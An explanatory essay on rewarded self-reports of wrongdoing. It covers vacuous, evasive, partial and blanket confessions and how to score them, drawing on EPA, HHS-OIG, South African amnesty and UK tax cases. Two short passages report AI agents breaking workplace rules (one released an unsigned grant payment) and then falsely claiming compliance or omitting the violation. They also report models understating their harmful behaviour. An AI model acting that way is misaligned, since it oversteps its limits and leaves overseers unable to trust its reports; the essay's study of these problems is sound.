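# Vacuous, evasive and blanket confessions in rewarded self-reporting

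## What a rewarded self-report is, and how it can be satisfied without informing anyone

A rewarded self-report is an account that a person, a firm or an AI system gives of its own wrongdoing in return for a benefit, such as a payment, a lighter penalty or immunity. In competition law, for example, leniency programmes let the first member of a cartel to come forward with evidence escape all or much of its fine. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing the European trucks cartel, while Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault got reductions that depended on how early and how fully they cooperated.

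The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a scheme of this kind, the Audit Policy, since 1995. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) describe its terms in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. The EPA splits a fine into a part that recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule and a "gravity" part that punishes the firm. A firm pays none of the gravity part if it finds a violation through systematic self-audits, discloses it unprompted within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and cooperates throughout. If it finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA cuts the gravity part by 75 percent. Repeated violations do not qualify, nor do those that have caused or may cause serious harm.

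The *reporter* is the party that reports on its own conduct, and the *assessor* is the party that judges the report and sets the reward or penalty. An *item* is one separately checkable admission, such as an admission of one act or one breached duty. The reporter knows facts about its conduct that the assessor does not, and the assessor offers the reward in exchange for them.

### Why an assessor pays for admissions

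The standard reason for punishing people less when they admit a wrong is that looking for wrongs is expensive. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. An authority examines each person with probability *p*. Each examination costs *c* and always reveals the truth, and anyone found guilty pays a sanction *s*. A guilty person who keeps quiet therefore expects to lose *p* × *s*. The authority also lets people admit the act, pay a smaller sum *r* for certain, and avoid examination. A guilty person who cares only about the average loss will report whenever *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

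Suppose a firm has a one in five chance of being examined and the sanction is 50,000 euros. A guilty firm that stays silent then loses 10,000 euros on average, so it will report itself if the charge for doing so is 10,000 or slightly less. Its reward is the 40,000 it saves against the full sanction. Deterrence does not suffer, because a firm considering the act now faces a certain loss of 10,000 instead of an expected loss of 10,000. The authority spends less because it examines fewer firms. Among 1,000 firms, 300 of them guilty, it used to examine 200. Once the 300 report, it examines a fifth of the other 700, which is 140. Innocent firms stay silent, since an admission would cost them 10,000 and silence costs them nothing.

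Self-reporting saves enforcement effort only when an admission replaces an examination. If police post an officer at a junction to catch illegal turns, the officer still has to stay there after a driver confesses, and Kaplow and Shavell conclude that self-reporting may save nothing in such cases.

Not everyone confesses in practice, and Kaplow and Shavell offer some reasons. The discount for confessing may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk of staying silent, while others know that their own chance of detection is unusually low. A reporter may also not know what it has done. For example, a firm can use a chemical without realising that the law lists it as toxic. This last problem matters when the reporter is an AI system. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models judged their own behavior from an abstract description of a situation. Their direct self-reports correlated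 with their actual behavior at only +0.04, and they understated their harmful behavior. However, those experiments concern what a model would do in a described situation. A model that can still read the record of its work is probably better able to report on it accurately.

A report in this first model is a yes or a no. There is one kind of act, so a reporter cannot be vague about which one it admits. Kaplow and Shavell go on to a second version with many acts of increasing harm, in which each person has committed at most one and reports its number from a fixed list. The charge rises with the harm, up to a ceiling. Anyone who admits a lesser act still faces examination, with probability

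(*R* − *r*) / (*s* − *r*),

where *r* is the charge for the admitted act, *R* the highest charge on the list and *s* the maximum sanction. Keep *s* at 50,000 and let *R* be 10,000. A person who admits nothing faces a 20 percent chance of examination. A person who admits a minor act with a charge of 2,000 faces 8,000/48,000, or about 17 percent, and only an admission that carries the highest charge ends the matter. The numbers leave a serious offender with nothing to gain from a minor plea: 2,000 for certain plus a one-in-six risk of losing another 48,000 comes to 10,000 again. An assessor who accepts the minor plea and drops the examination is inviting everyone to plead to the smallest thing on the list.

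Even here the reporter has done only one thing and picks one entry. Most real reporters could have done several things, and they describe them in their own words. If a list has 20 duties and each is either kept or breached, there are just over a million possible combinations, and a reporter using ordinary prose can also write sentences that match none of them. With that much freedom, a report can satisfy a scheme without informing anyone.

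### Vacuous, evasive, partial and blanket confessions

For example, a contractor maintains an office building under a contract that lists 20 duties. Over the year, the contractor breached four of them. It handed in the monthly log late (duty 3), skipped filter changes (duty 8), signed for fire alarm tests that never took place (duty 12) and did not report a worker's injury (duty 17). The building's owner, who is the assessor, does not know which duties the contractor breached and offers a reduced penalty for a confession.

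A *vacuous confession* names no item: "Mistakes were made in carrying out the contract." An *evasive confession* names something true but avoids the serious or checkable part: "Our monthly log sometimes reached you late." A *partial confession* admits some of the wrongs and presents them as the full list: "We handed in the log late and skipped filter changes, and otherwise we kept to the contract." A *blanket confession* admits every item, or so many that nobody can tell which are true: "We accept that we fell short on all 20 duties."

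The contractor could also be evasive about a larger breach by writing "alarm testing fell behind schedule". This concerns the right duty but leaves out that the contractor signed for tests nobody carried out. Whether the owner should count it as an admission of breaching duty 12 depends on what the scheme requires of an admission.

Evasive reports occur even when confessions aren't rewarded. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave AI agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a workplace rule. An AI judge sorted the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke the rule. In 49 runs, the agent described what it had done without calling it a violation. In 60 it falsely claimed to have complied, and in 2 it left the violation out. It disclosed the violation with a justification in 43 and plainly in 24. One agent released a grant payment that lacked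 a required signature, using a route reserved for payments that a bank had returned. It reported, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation." All 178 runs come from tasks on which the agent broke the rule only when instructed to keep going until the work was done, so the proportions may not hold in other settings.

The EPA's Audit Policy rewards firms for disclosing violations, and the violations they disclosed were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those that the EPA found by its ordinary methods. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17.0 percent of the others. In one batch of 600 disclosures that the EPA publicised, 511 concerned the telephone company GTE, which had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric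 acid. A paperwork violation can be serious if it hides a large store of something dangerous, but the fines that the EPA proposed before any discount also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious than the others.

None of this proves that any particular firm held back something worse. The policy excludes serious harm, and an internal audit may find missing forms more easily than leaks. As evidence that the policy worked, the EPA cited the roughly 670 organisations that had made disclosures, but that number would be the same if every one of them had admitted only late paperwork. The EPA later moved almost all disclosures to a web portal that processes them automatically, which presumably gives officials fewer chances to question what a disclosure leaves out.

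### Precision, recall and the base rate

We can compare the contractor's possible reports by counting the true admissions, the *false admissions* (items the contractor admitted that did not happen) and the *omissions* (items that happened but the contractor did not admit).

| Report | Duties admitted | True admissions | False admissions | Omissions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
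| Complete and specific | 3, 8, 12, 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Vacuous | none | 0 | 0 | 4 | undefined | 0% |
| Evasive | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| Partial | 3, 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Blanket | all 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

*Precision* is the share of admitted items that are true, and *recall* is the share of true items that the reporter admits. Both measures come from research on search engines. The *base rate* is the share of all possible items that are true, here 4 out of 20, or 20 percent.

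The textbook chapter *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* explains why the share of the 20 duties that a report gets right is a misleading measure when true items are rare. A contractor who admits nothing is right about the 16 duties it kept, so its empty report scores 80 percent. Precision and recall leave those 16 out of the count. Admitting more items can never lower recall but usually lowers precision, so an assessor who wants a single number has to combine the two, most often as the F1 score.

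A reporter that confesses to a breach in every case gets a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate, which is the share of cases that contain a breach. A reporter that never confesses gets a recall of 0, and its precision is undefined because there are no confessions to divide by. Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013) give these values for predictions about biological networks in *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, and the same arithmetic applies to confessions. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* puts the precision of marking every item positive at 50 percent when true and false items are equally common, and at 9 percent when there are ten false items for every true one. Without the base rate, an assessor who sees a precision of 50 percent can't tell whether the reporter took care.

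The evasive and partial confessions both have perfect precision because everything they admit is true, so an owner who checks each admission will find no errors. Their flaw is what they omit. The owner can count the omissions only with some knowledge of the breaches that does not come from the contractor.

### Why a vacuous and a blanket confession are worth the same

The vacuous and the blanket confession are at opposite ends of the table when ranked by recall, but the owner learns nothing about any particular duty from either.

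We can see this by measuring how far a message shifts the owner's probabilities. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, describe a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which divides the probability of a state of the world after the signal by its probability before, and takes the logarithm to base 2. A signal that changes nothing gives a ratio of 1, or 0 bits. Suppose the owner starts with a 20 percent probability of breach for every duty. A credible admission of breaching duty 12 raises the probability for that duty to 100 percent, a ratio of 5, or about 2.3 bits. "Mistakes were made" leaves it at 20 percent. So does "we fell short on all 20 duties", because the contractor would have included duty 12 whether or not it had tested the alarms. If the owner knew there were exactly four breaches, there would be 4,845 possible sets of four. The complete report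 narrows these to one, while the vacuous and blanket confessions rule out none.

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines a pooling equilibrium as one in which every type of sender chooses the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Contractors with different records will pool if one all-purpose sentence earns them all the same reward and a specific admission would leave them worse off. The owner learns nothing from that sentence, whether it names no duties or all of them.

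The owner does learn from "Mistakes were made" that something went wrong, provided that a contractor with a clean record would not say it. This is the bare yes of the first model, which is informative because an innocent contractor would lose money by admitting fault. If the assessor pays for confessions and charges nothing for false ones, a contractor with a clean record has every reason to say it too, and the owner can no longer infer that anything went wrong.

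Blanket confessions also come in degrees. Suppose a contractor has twenty duties and confesses to breaching ten of them, including the four he really breached. His confession has a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 100 percent. An owner who knows that contractors pad their lists this way can raise the probability of a breach from 20 to 40 percent for each listed duty and rule out the other ten. This helps, but the owner must still inspect ten duties to find four breaches.

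The partial confession can leave the owner worse off than no confession, because the owner has good reason to believe it. The contractor volunteered both admissions, and both are true. If the owner also accepts the assurance that the contractor "otherwise kept to the contract", their estimate of the probability of a breach of duty 12 drops from 20 percent to nearly zero, and nobody inspects the fire alarms.

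## Deciding what a valid admission must contain

The owner of the office building has to decide whether admitting that "alarm testing fell behind schedule" is enough to earn the contractor a lower penalty. If the rules don't settle this in advance, the two sides will argue about it after the contractor has confessed, and the contractor can fairly complain that nobody asked for more. So the designer of a scheme first has to choose which facts a report must state to qualify for any reward. South Africa had this problem in the 1990s, when a committee granted amnesty to 37 people who had not named any offence, and a court made the committee start again.

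### The amnesty applications of the ANC leaders

After apartheid ended, South Africa offered amnesty for political crimes to people on every side of the conflict, provided that they told the truth about them. Under the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act, 1995*, people applied to the Amnesty Committee, part of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and had to make "a full disclosure of all relevant facts". The application had to concern an act, omission or offence that had a political objective and was a crime or a delict (the South African term for a civil wrong). Nobody could then prosecute or sue a successful applicant over that act.

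The Act covered people who had advised, planned, directed, commanded or ordered an act, as well as those who had carried it out, so leaders could apply for amnesty for an operation they had approved. For every amnesty it granted, the committee had to publish enough information to identify the act.

On 9 May 1997 the African National Congress (ANC), which had led the struggle against apartheid and now governed South Africa, submitted amnesty applications from 29 of its leaders. They included Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, who both later became president. All 29 relied on one shared declaration, which the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999) reproduces in its decision. The declaration states that the ANC set up an armed wing and a security organ and encouraged self-defence units in the townships. If any of these bodies' activities could "in any manner whatsoever be regarded as" offences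 under the Act, the leaders wrote, "we collectively take full responsibility".

This confession was vacuous because it named no act, and blanket because it covered everything the members of these bodies had done over 34 years. The leaders also made it conditional by accepting responsibility for any offences that might have occurred without stating that any had.

The applicants had told the committee that they had committed no specific acts themselves and did not know what their followers had done. On 28 November 1997 the committee nevertheless granted amnesty to 37 applicants, 21 from the ANC's list and 16 who had applied separately. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, the committee met in chambers, heard no evidence and granted amnesty for "all offences associated with a political objective" that the applicants had committed or authorised.

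The Commission then took its own committee's decision to court, as did the National Party, which had governed under apartheid. The Commission's chairperson alleged that the committee had not identified the offences it was granting amnesty for, considered whether each was political, or satisfied itself that the applicants had disclosed them fully. The chairperson also alleged that it had not asked whether the offences involved gross violations of human rights, which would have required a hearing. The last three failings follow from the first, because without a named act nobody can tell whether it was political, whether the account of it is complete or whether somebody died. The court set the amnesties aside and ordered the committee to consider the applications again, including whether they met the Act's requirements.

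The committee asked the ANC for details. In a letter of 10 November 1998, the party replied that it had picked the 29 because, to its knowledge, none of them had done anything that needed amnesty. It said they could not answer questions about specific acts, "since there are none". In March 1999 the committee refused the 27 applications that remained on the ANC's list. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Refused Amnesty to 79 ANC Members* (1999) reports that on 6 April the committee refused amnesty to another 79 ANC members and leaders for the same reason.

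The *TRC Final Report* corrects the impression among some South Africans that this meant the leaders could now face prosecution. The committee found that, by the leaders' own account, they had committed no offences, so there was nothing for an amnesty to cover.

The leaders had a serious case for applying as they did. Ordinary members had fought in a struggle that the leadership directed, and now had to confess in their own names. In its letter, the ANC explained that its leaders did not want to "abandon or desert" them by suggesting that only they had to apply. The leaders also hoped members would follow their example. They denied wanting a blanket amnesty, since they believed each of the 29 would withstand detailed scrutiny. The Commission itself had called on people in leadership positions to apply, so the leaders could reasonably think they were doing what it had asked. People who found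 and direct an armed organisation also bear some responsibility for what it does, even if they never hear of a particular operation.

The committee commended the gesture but pointed out that the leaders could have supported their members' applications without applying themselves. The ANC did not need the leaders' applications either, because once a member received amnesty for an act, nobody could hold the organisation liable for it. This protection covered only acts for which somebody had come forward. Human Rights Watch backed the refusal, arguing that ANC members had to take individual responsibility for what they did.

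If an amnesty is meant to exchange freedom from prosecution for facts, the committee was right to refuse, because the declaration contained no facts about any particular killing or abduction. A public statement of political responsibility may still be worth having, but a scheme can collect such statements separately, without rewarding them.

However, the rule that an applicant must disclose an offence left the committee unable to help anyone who was innocent. Some applicants insisted that a court had wrongly convicted them, and in some cases their co-applicants confirmed it. The committee referred those cases to the Department of Justice in the hope of a presidential pardon. An innocent prisoner might have done better to confess falsely. Any scheme whose reporters may already be serving a punishment needs a separate route for people who did nothing wrong.

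### The Self-Disclosure Protocol, field by field

The Amnesty Committee had to work out what an application must contain from the general words of a statute, whereas the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) has written a list of what a self-disclosure must contain. HHS-OIG polices fraud against public health programmes such as Medicare, and since 1998 it has run a Self-Disclosure Protocol for hospitals, doctors, suppliers and others. Those who report their own potential fraud generally pay at least 1.5 times the loss they caused, a lower multiple than HHS-OIG normally requires when the government starts the investigation.

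HHS-OIG's *Updated OIG's Provider Self-Disclosure Protocol* (2013) lists 11 items a submission must include. Several are administrative, such as the reporter's address and the name of someone who can sign a settlement. The admission consists of a description of the conduct, the laws at issue, an acknowledgment and an estimate of the loss.

To describe the conduct, the reporter must give the types of claims or transactions involved, the period, and the people and entities it believes took part, with the role of each. A clinic therefore cannot just write that "billing irregularities occurred".

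The reporter must also identify the particular laws that the conduct may have broken. It "should not refer broadly to, for example, 'Federal laws, rules, and regulations'", and HHS-OIG considers even "the Social Security Act" too broad. Describing the conduct is not enough, because the same payment to a doctor can be ordinary business or an illegal kickback depending on why the company made it. HHS-OIG expects reporters to analyse every arrangement with a physician and decide whether it may breach the anti-kickback statute, the separate law on physicians' referrals, or both. A company that names the anti-kickback statute commits itself to an interpretation of its conduct that investigators can test.

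The reporter must also acknowledge that the conduct is a potential violation. HHS-OIG says that a statement such as "the Government may think there is a violation, but we disagree" may show that the matter doesn't belong in the scheme. Nor can a company describe a business arrangement and ask whether it is illegal. In HHS-OIG's experience, reporters who avoid the acknowledgment are more likely to send unclear or incomplete submissions, although it gives no figures. The word "potential" makes the requirement easier to accept, because the company need not concede that it broke the law. But the company cannot leave the assessor to find out whether there was any offence at all, as the ANC leaders did.

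Estimating the loss takes the most work. In a case of false billing, the reporter either reviews every affected claim or reviews a random sample of at least 100 and multiplies the average overpayment by the total number of affected claims. If a sample of 100 claims out of 5,000 shows an average overpayment of 40 dollars, the estimated loss is 200,000 dollars, and at the usual minimum of 1.5 times the loss, the company pays 300,000 dollars. Two rules keep the reporter from understating the loss. A sampled claim with missing paperwork counts as an error, so losing a file does not help, and the reporter may not subtract cases in which the government paid too little. HHS-OIG then checks the calculation.

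HHS-OIG has revised the protocol twice since. Its *Updated OIG’s Health Care Fraud Self-Disclosure Protocol* (2021) keeps the warning about citing the law in general terms, asks for a loss figure for each health programme as well as the total, and raises the minimum settlements. The October 2026 version no longer accepts disclosures of federal crimes, which now go to the Department of Justice, but still requires reporters to acknowledge a potential violation, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ, HHS Announce One-Stop Shop for Companies* (2026).

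A week later the two departments opened a six-month pilot for civil claims under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Legal 500's *DOJ, HHS Launch Healthcare FCA Self-Disclosure Pilot Program* (2026) says a company must submit a description of the conduct, the legal requirements it may have broken, the period, documents that show how the conduct worked, and financial records. In return the company gets a settlement "with no factual admissions", which is attractive if it expects other lawsuits over the same conduct. So an assessor can demand very detailed facts and still spare the reporter a formal admission. The ANC leaders did the opposite and accepted responsibility without giving facts. An assessor who can get only one of the two should usually take the facts, because they make it possible to check the conduct, repair the damage and look for similar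 cases.

The building's owner could adapt HHS-OIG's fields to the contractor's false signatures for fire alarm tests.

| Field | What HHS-OIG asks for | What the contractor would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Type of claim or transaction, period, people and their roles | "From March to August our site manager signed for monthly fire alarm tests that nobody carried out." |
| Rule | The particular laws | "Duty 12 of the contract." |
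| Acknowledgment | That the conduct is a potential violation | "We accept that this may breach duty 12." |
| Size | Loss to each programme, and the total | "Six tests, for which you paid us 300 euros each." |

"Alarm testing fell behind schedule" fails on every row of the form. It gives no period or number of tests, cites no duty, acknowledges no breach and has no signatures. The owner can reject it by comparing it with the form, without knowing anything about the alarms. But the owner cannot use the form to check whether a completed entry is true or whether the contractor has left out other breaches.

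### Pass or fail, or credit by degrees

HHS-OIG lists the information a self-disclosure must contain and warns on its page *Health Care Fraud Self-Disclosure* that it may reject submissions that lack required information. The alternative is to give more credit for a better report, as the UK does with tax penalties.

Under the Finance Act 2007, a taxpayer who sends in an inaccurate return pays a penalty set as a percentage of the tax at stake. For a deliberate error that the taxpayer took no steps to hide, the penalty is between 20 and 70 percent if they come forward unprompted, and between 35 and 70 percent if they disclose only when they have reason to think HM Revenue and Customs is about to find out. The quality of the disclosure decides where in the range the penalty falls. HM Revenue and Customs' guidance gives up to 30 percent of the available reduction for telling it about the error,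 up to 40 percent for helping it work out the amount and up to 30 percent for giving it access to records.

Suppose three people each deliberately underpaid their tax by 10,000 pounds and came forward unprompted. The first explains the error fully, helps to calculate the tax and gives access to the records, so pays the minimum penalty of 2,000 pounds. The second explains everything but ignores letters and withholds the records. The explanation earns 30 percent of the 50-point reduction, or 15 points, which leaves a penalty of 5,500 pounds. The third writes only that "some of the figures may be off". If an official gives this a sixth of the credit for telling, the penalty drops by 2.5 points to 6,750 pounds.

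The third taxpayer shows the weakness of grading. A vague report still earns 250 pounds, and if it takes no effort to write, everyone with something to hide has a reason to write one. A pass-or-fail rule pays nothing for such a report and is also easier to predict, which matters to a reporter deciding whether to come forward.

But a pass-or-fail rule gives reporters no incentive to say more, whether or not they can meet the standard. A reporter who has already met it gains nothing by naming the manager who ordered the false signatures, and one who cannot meet it has no reason to share what they do know. Grading rewards both for disclosing more. The UK weights give most of that reward for things a vague reporter cannot supply, since helping to calculate an error requires saying what the error was.

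An assessor can combine the two rules by requiring a few facts before giving any credit, then grading whatever the admission adds. The contractor might have to state the duty, the act and the period. An admission that does so could cut the penalty by 4,000 euros, with up to 3,000 more for dates and amounts and another 3,000 for the records that prove them. "Mistakes were made" would earn nothing, and the contractor would still have a reason to go beyond the minimum. The grading could use a simple three-level scale of specificity, of the kind researchers have applied to language models' reports.

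An assessor needs to be clear about what it is grading. The US Department of Justice also gives companies different amounts of credit for disclosing crimes. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ’s Fraud Division and HHS-OIG Streamline Self-Disclosure of Criminal Healthcare Fraud* (2026), a company that meets every condition generally avoids prosecution. One that reports in good faith but doesn't meet the definition of a voluntary disclosure can get 50 to 75 percent off the bottom of the fine range, and in other cases the department will recommend no more than 50 percent off. The middle tier is useful because a well-meaning company doesn't lose all credit for a procedural mistake. However, the tiers depend on whether the company came forward, cooperated and put things right, and on how bad the conduct was, so they don't directly measure how specific the first report was.

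### How large an item should be

Each admission must contain the required facts, so the scheme must also define what counts as one admission. Otherwise reporters will split or combine admissions to suit themselves. A contractor paid for each admission will present one neglected filter as ten admissions. If it is charged for each one instead, it will cover ten breaches with a single sentence about "shortcomings in maintenance".

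Some simple algebra shows when this pays. Let a scheme give a reward of *c* for each item plus *k* for each euro of harm admitted. A fault that did harm *A* earns

*c* + *kA*

as a single item. Divided into *n* items whose harms add up to *A*, it earns

*nc* + *kA*.

A reporter who splits one admission into *n* items gains (*n* − 1)*c*, where *c* is the reward per item. If *c* is a charge instead, merging the items saves the same amount. The number of items has no effect only when *c* is zero, because the total then depends entirely on the amount of harm.

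HHS-OIG's multiplier comes close to this. At 1.5 times the loss, a company pays 75,000 dollars whether it reports one 50,000-dollar billing fault or ten 5,000-dollar faults. The exception is the minimum settlement, now 20,000 dollars for conduct other than kickbacks. Ten separate settlements would cost 200,000 dollars, so companies have a reason to combine small matters. That does little harm here, because a combined submission still has to list the types of claims, the dates and the amounts.

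When a wrong has no price, as is often the case, the assessor has to set the items and their weights beforehand. The contract divides the contractor's work into 20 duties, so the owner can treat each duty as one item, however many sentences the contractor spends on it. Each item also needs a measure of extent, so that a contractor who falsely signed for twelve alarm tests and admits to one doesn't get credit for the whole of duty 12. The owner could set the credit for that duty at 1,200 euros and divide it among the year's twelve monthly tests, at 100 euros each. Twelve separate entries would earn 1,200 euros, and so would one entry listing all twelve months. "Some tests" would earn nothing, because it identifies no month. A single sentence about "neglecting safety", meant to cover filters, alarms and the injured worker, would also earn nothing, because each duty needs its own entry.

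An act and its concealment should count as one item. Otherwise the contractor could get credit for admitting that it missed some tests while keeping quiet about the signatures. According to the *TRC Final Report*, the Amnesty Committee also treated the whole incident as one unit. Applicants had to give a truthful account of their own and other people's parts in planning and carrying it out, and of later steps such as destroying evidence. The committee refused amnesty to applicants who lied about any material aspect.

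The same choice left a gap, because applicants did not have to mention incidents they had not applied for. Critics objected that this let people confess to what investigators might find and hold back what nobody was likely to uncover. The committee maintained that the Act allowed no other reading but accepted that the criticism was "serious and substantial". Larger items would have narrowed the gap. If everything a police unit did in a year had counted as one item, an applicant who left out a single abduction would have lost the whole amnesty, even if he had honestly forgotten it. Some people would not have applied for fear of that. Small items are easier to check and to complete, but the scheme then needs some other way to discourage reporters from leaving whole items out.

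### Reporters who do not know the details yet

The requirements so far make confession more work, and an honest reporter may not be able to meet them. A hospital that has just found a batch of suspicious bills does not know how many there are or who approved them. If it must find out before reporting, it may wait for months or decide not to report. A dishonest reporter, who knows exactly what it did, can fill in the form at once.

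HHS-OIG's history lends the objection some support. Its first voluntary disclosure scheme was a two-year pilot that began in 1995. According to FindLaw's *OIG Issues Guidelines for Voluntary Disclosure of Health Care Fraud*, the requirements were very onerous and very few providers took part. The 1998 protocol dropped the conditions that companies had to meet before disclosing, as Wiggin and Dana's *OIG Releases New Self-Disclosure Protocols for Health Care Providers* (1999) describes, and more of them came forward. But the pilot was open only to four kinds of provider in five states, and the 1998 protocol removed that limit too, so the onerous requirements may not explain the low participation.

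Later figures make it hard to argue that a detailed list of required contents necessarily deters reporters. HHS-OIG had resolved just over 800 disclosures by the time of the 2013 revision, or about 50 a year. By the end of 2020 the total was over 2,200, or roughly 180 a year after that revision, under a protocol with a long list of required fields and a tighter deadline for completing them. The protocol shouldn't get all the credit for the increase, because US law also exposes providers to penalties if they keep an overpayment for more than 60 days after identifying it, and a submission under the protocol suspends that deadline.

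The protocol also lets a company submit before finishing its investigation if it certifies that it will finish within 90 days, and the company can defer its estimate of the loss for the same period. The National Law Review's *DOJ and HHS-OIG Coordinate Healthcare Fraud Self-Disclosures* (2026) confirms that the latest version keeps the 90-day limit. However, the company must still describe the conduct and name the laws involved when it first submits.

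Cartel enforcement has a more developed form of the provisional report, called a marker. The US Department of Justice has had a leniency programme for cartels since 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993 (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026). Only the first company to report gets the full reward, so a company that stopped to investigate might lose its place to a rival. A marker holds its place while it investigates. The company's lawyer tells the department that there is some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, describes the violation's general nature, identifies the industry or product and names the client. The department commonly allows 30 days to complete the application and can extend this. The company keeps its place if it finishes in time, and otherwise the marker lapses.

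A marker requires much less information than HHS-OIG's form, but it isn't a vacuous confession. The lawyer has to describe the product specifically enough for officials to tell whether another company has already reported the same cartel. "Our client may have infringed competition law" would be too vague. A provisional report has to identify the item, but it can leave most of the item's details blank.

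How complete a first admission must be depends on what the assessor needs the information for. The National Law Review's *A More Unified Path to Self-Disclosure* (2026) points out that the Department of Justice wants to hear about crimes "at the earliest possible time", even if the company has not finished investigating, whereas HHS-OIG expects the investigation to come first. Evidence against individuals goes stale while a company investigates, but a loss to Medicare can be calculated just as well three months later. The False Claims Act pilot is stricter than either. Officials will not review partial submissions, and a company has no general right to repair an incomplete one, although it has until 22 April 2027 to prepare. That may suit large companies with lawyers and accountants, but a marker would probably serve a small clinic better if it has only just noticed a problem.

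A contractor could abuse provisional reports by filing a one-line placeholder for each of its 20 duties on the first day of the scheme, then completing only those for breaches that the owner seemed about to discover. This would amount to a blanket confession made in stages. Two rules would remove most of the incentive to do this. First, a placeholder should earn no money until the contractor completes it, so that filing one secures only an earlier date. Second, when a placeholder lapses, the owner should inspect the duty it named. This would direct the owner to any real breach the contractor was holding back, and would do little harm to a contractor that had filed the placeholder by mistake.

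## Scoring an itemized report by precision and recall

Once every duty has its own entry, the owner of the office building can check the contractor's report one duty at a time. Suppose an inspection later shows which of the 20 duties the contractor breached. The owner can then count the true admissions, false admissions, omissions and correct denials. To set a penalty reduction, the owner has to combine these counts into a single number, and the formula determines which reports are worth making.

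### Recall alone and precision alone

An owner who pays for recall, the share of breaches admitted, rewards blanket confessions, which the contractor can write without opening its records. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), by van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, calculates the best average score that a method can get on common measures while ignoring the evidence, and for recall that score is 1, the maximum.

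Precision, the share of admissions that are true, favours very short reports. Admitting only the late log scores 1, so a second admission can only lower the score. If the contractor is certain about the log and 95 percent sure that it skipped filter changes, admitting both reduces its expected precision from 1 to 0.975, so it will tell the owner only about the log.

The contractor may do just as well by admitting nothing. Its precision is then 0/0, so someone has to choose a value for it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated the precision of an empty set of predictions with scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, and got 0, 1 or no number, depending on one setting. If the owner's software returns 1, an empty report scores as high as a complete confession, with no risk of a mistake. If it returns 0, an empty report gets the lowest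 possible score, so even a wild guess is worth making. A scheme that rewards precision therefore has to state in its rules what score an empty report gets.

### F1 and the blanket confession

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/precision and 1/recall. The blanket confession, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, has an F1 of 2/(5 + 1), or about 0.33, while its ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision as it can in an ordinary average.

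Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write F1 in terms of counts, which comes to

F1 = 2 × true admissions / (items admitted + items that are true).

If there are *n* items and the base rate is *b*, then *bn* items are true. A blanket confession admits all *n* and gets *bn* right, so it scores 2*bn* / (*n* + *bn*), which simplifies to

2*b* / (1 + *b*).

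If a contractor has breached four of 20 duties, a blanket confession to all 20 gets an F1 score of 0.33. Admitting only the late log scores 2/(1 + 4), or 0.40, and admitting two of the breaches scores 0.67. F1 therefore ranks the blanket confession below even the evasive one, which is probably what the owner would want.

The ranking changes when breaches are common. If ten of 20 duties were breached, a blanket confession scores 0.67, the same as a contractor gets for correctly naming five of the ten and nothing else (2 × 5/(5 + 10)). In general, if a fraction *b* of all items are true, a blanket confession scores the same as naming a fraction *b* of the true items and no false ones. That is less than one item when four of the 20 duties were breached, and five when ten were. F1 is therefore a reasonable defence against blanket confessions only where most items are false.

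A score of 0.67 may look respectable to an owner who doesn't know this. Van de Bijl and colleagues used one data set in which about 46 percent of patients had heart disease, so diagnosing everybody with it scores 0.63. They trained five common kinds of model to make the diagnosis, and two scored below the blanket diagnosis on patients held back for testing. An assessor should work out 2*b*/(1 + *b*) before reading any F1 score.

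The same arithmetic makes reporters hard to compare. Baygin and colleagues consider a method that catches 80 percent of true items and wrongly marks 10 percent of the others. Its F1 is 0.84 when half the items are true and 0.016 when one in a thousand is. A contractor with many breaches can therefore score much higher than an equally careful one with few.

F1 also depends on whether contractors list the duties they breached or the duties they kept, because correct denials don't enter the formula. They have to list breaches. A contractor that breached four of its 20 duties then scores 0 for an empty report. If it listed kept duties instead, it could claim all 20, be right about 16, and score 32/36, or 0.89.

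### What a clean record scores

A contractor who committed breaches but admits none gets an F1 of 0 directly from the formula. If there were no breaches and the contractor truthfully admits none, the formula gives 0/0, so the score has to be set by convention.

Researchers handle undefined scores in different ways. Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, define 0/0 as 1, so the innocent contractor gets full marks. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) also gives a 1 when both the prediction and the truth are empty, and a 0 when only one is. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, gives an empty prediction an F1 of 0 and notes that this is purely a convention. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, give any undefined case the worst possible score, so that no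 method can gain by producing one.

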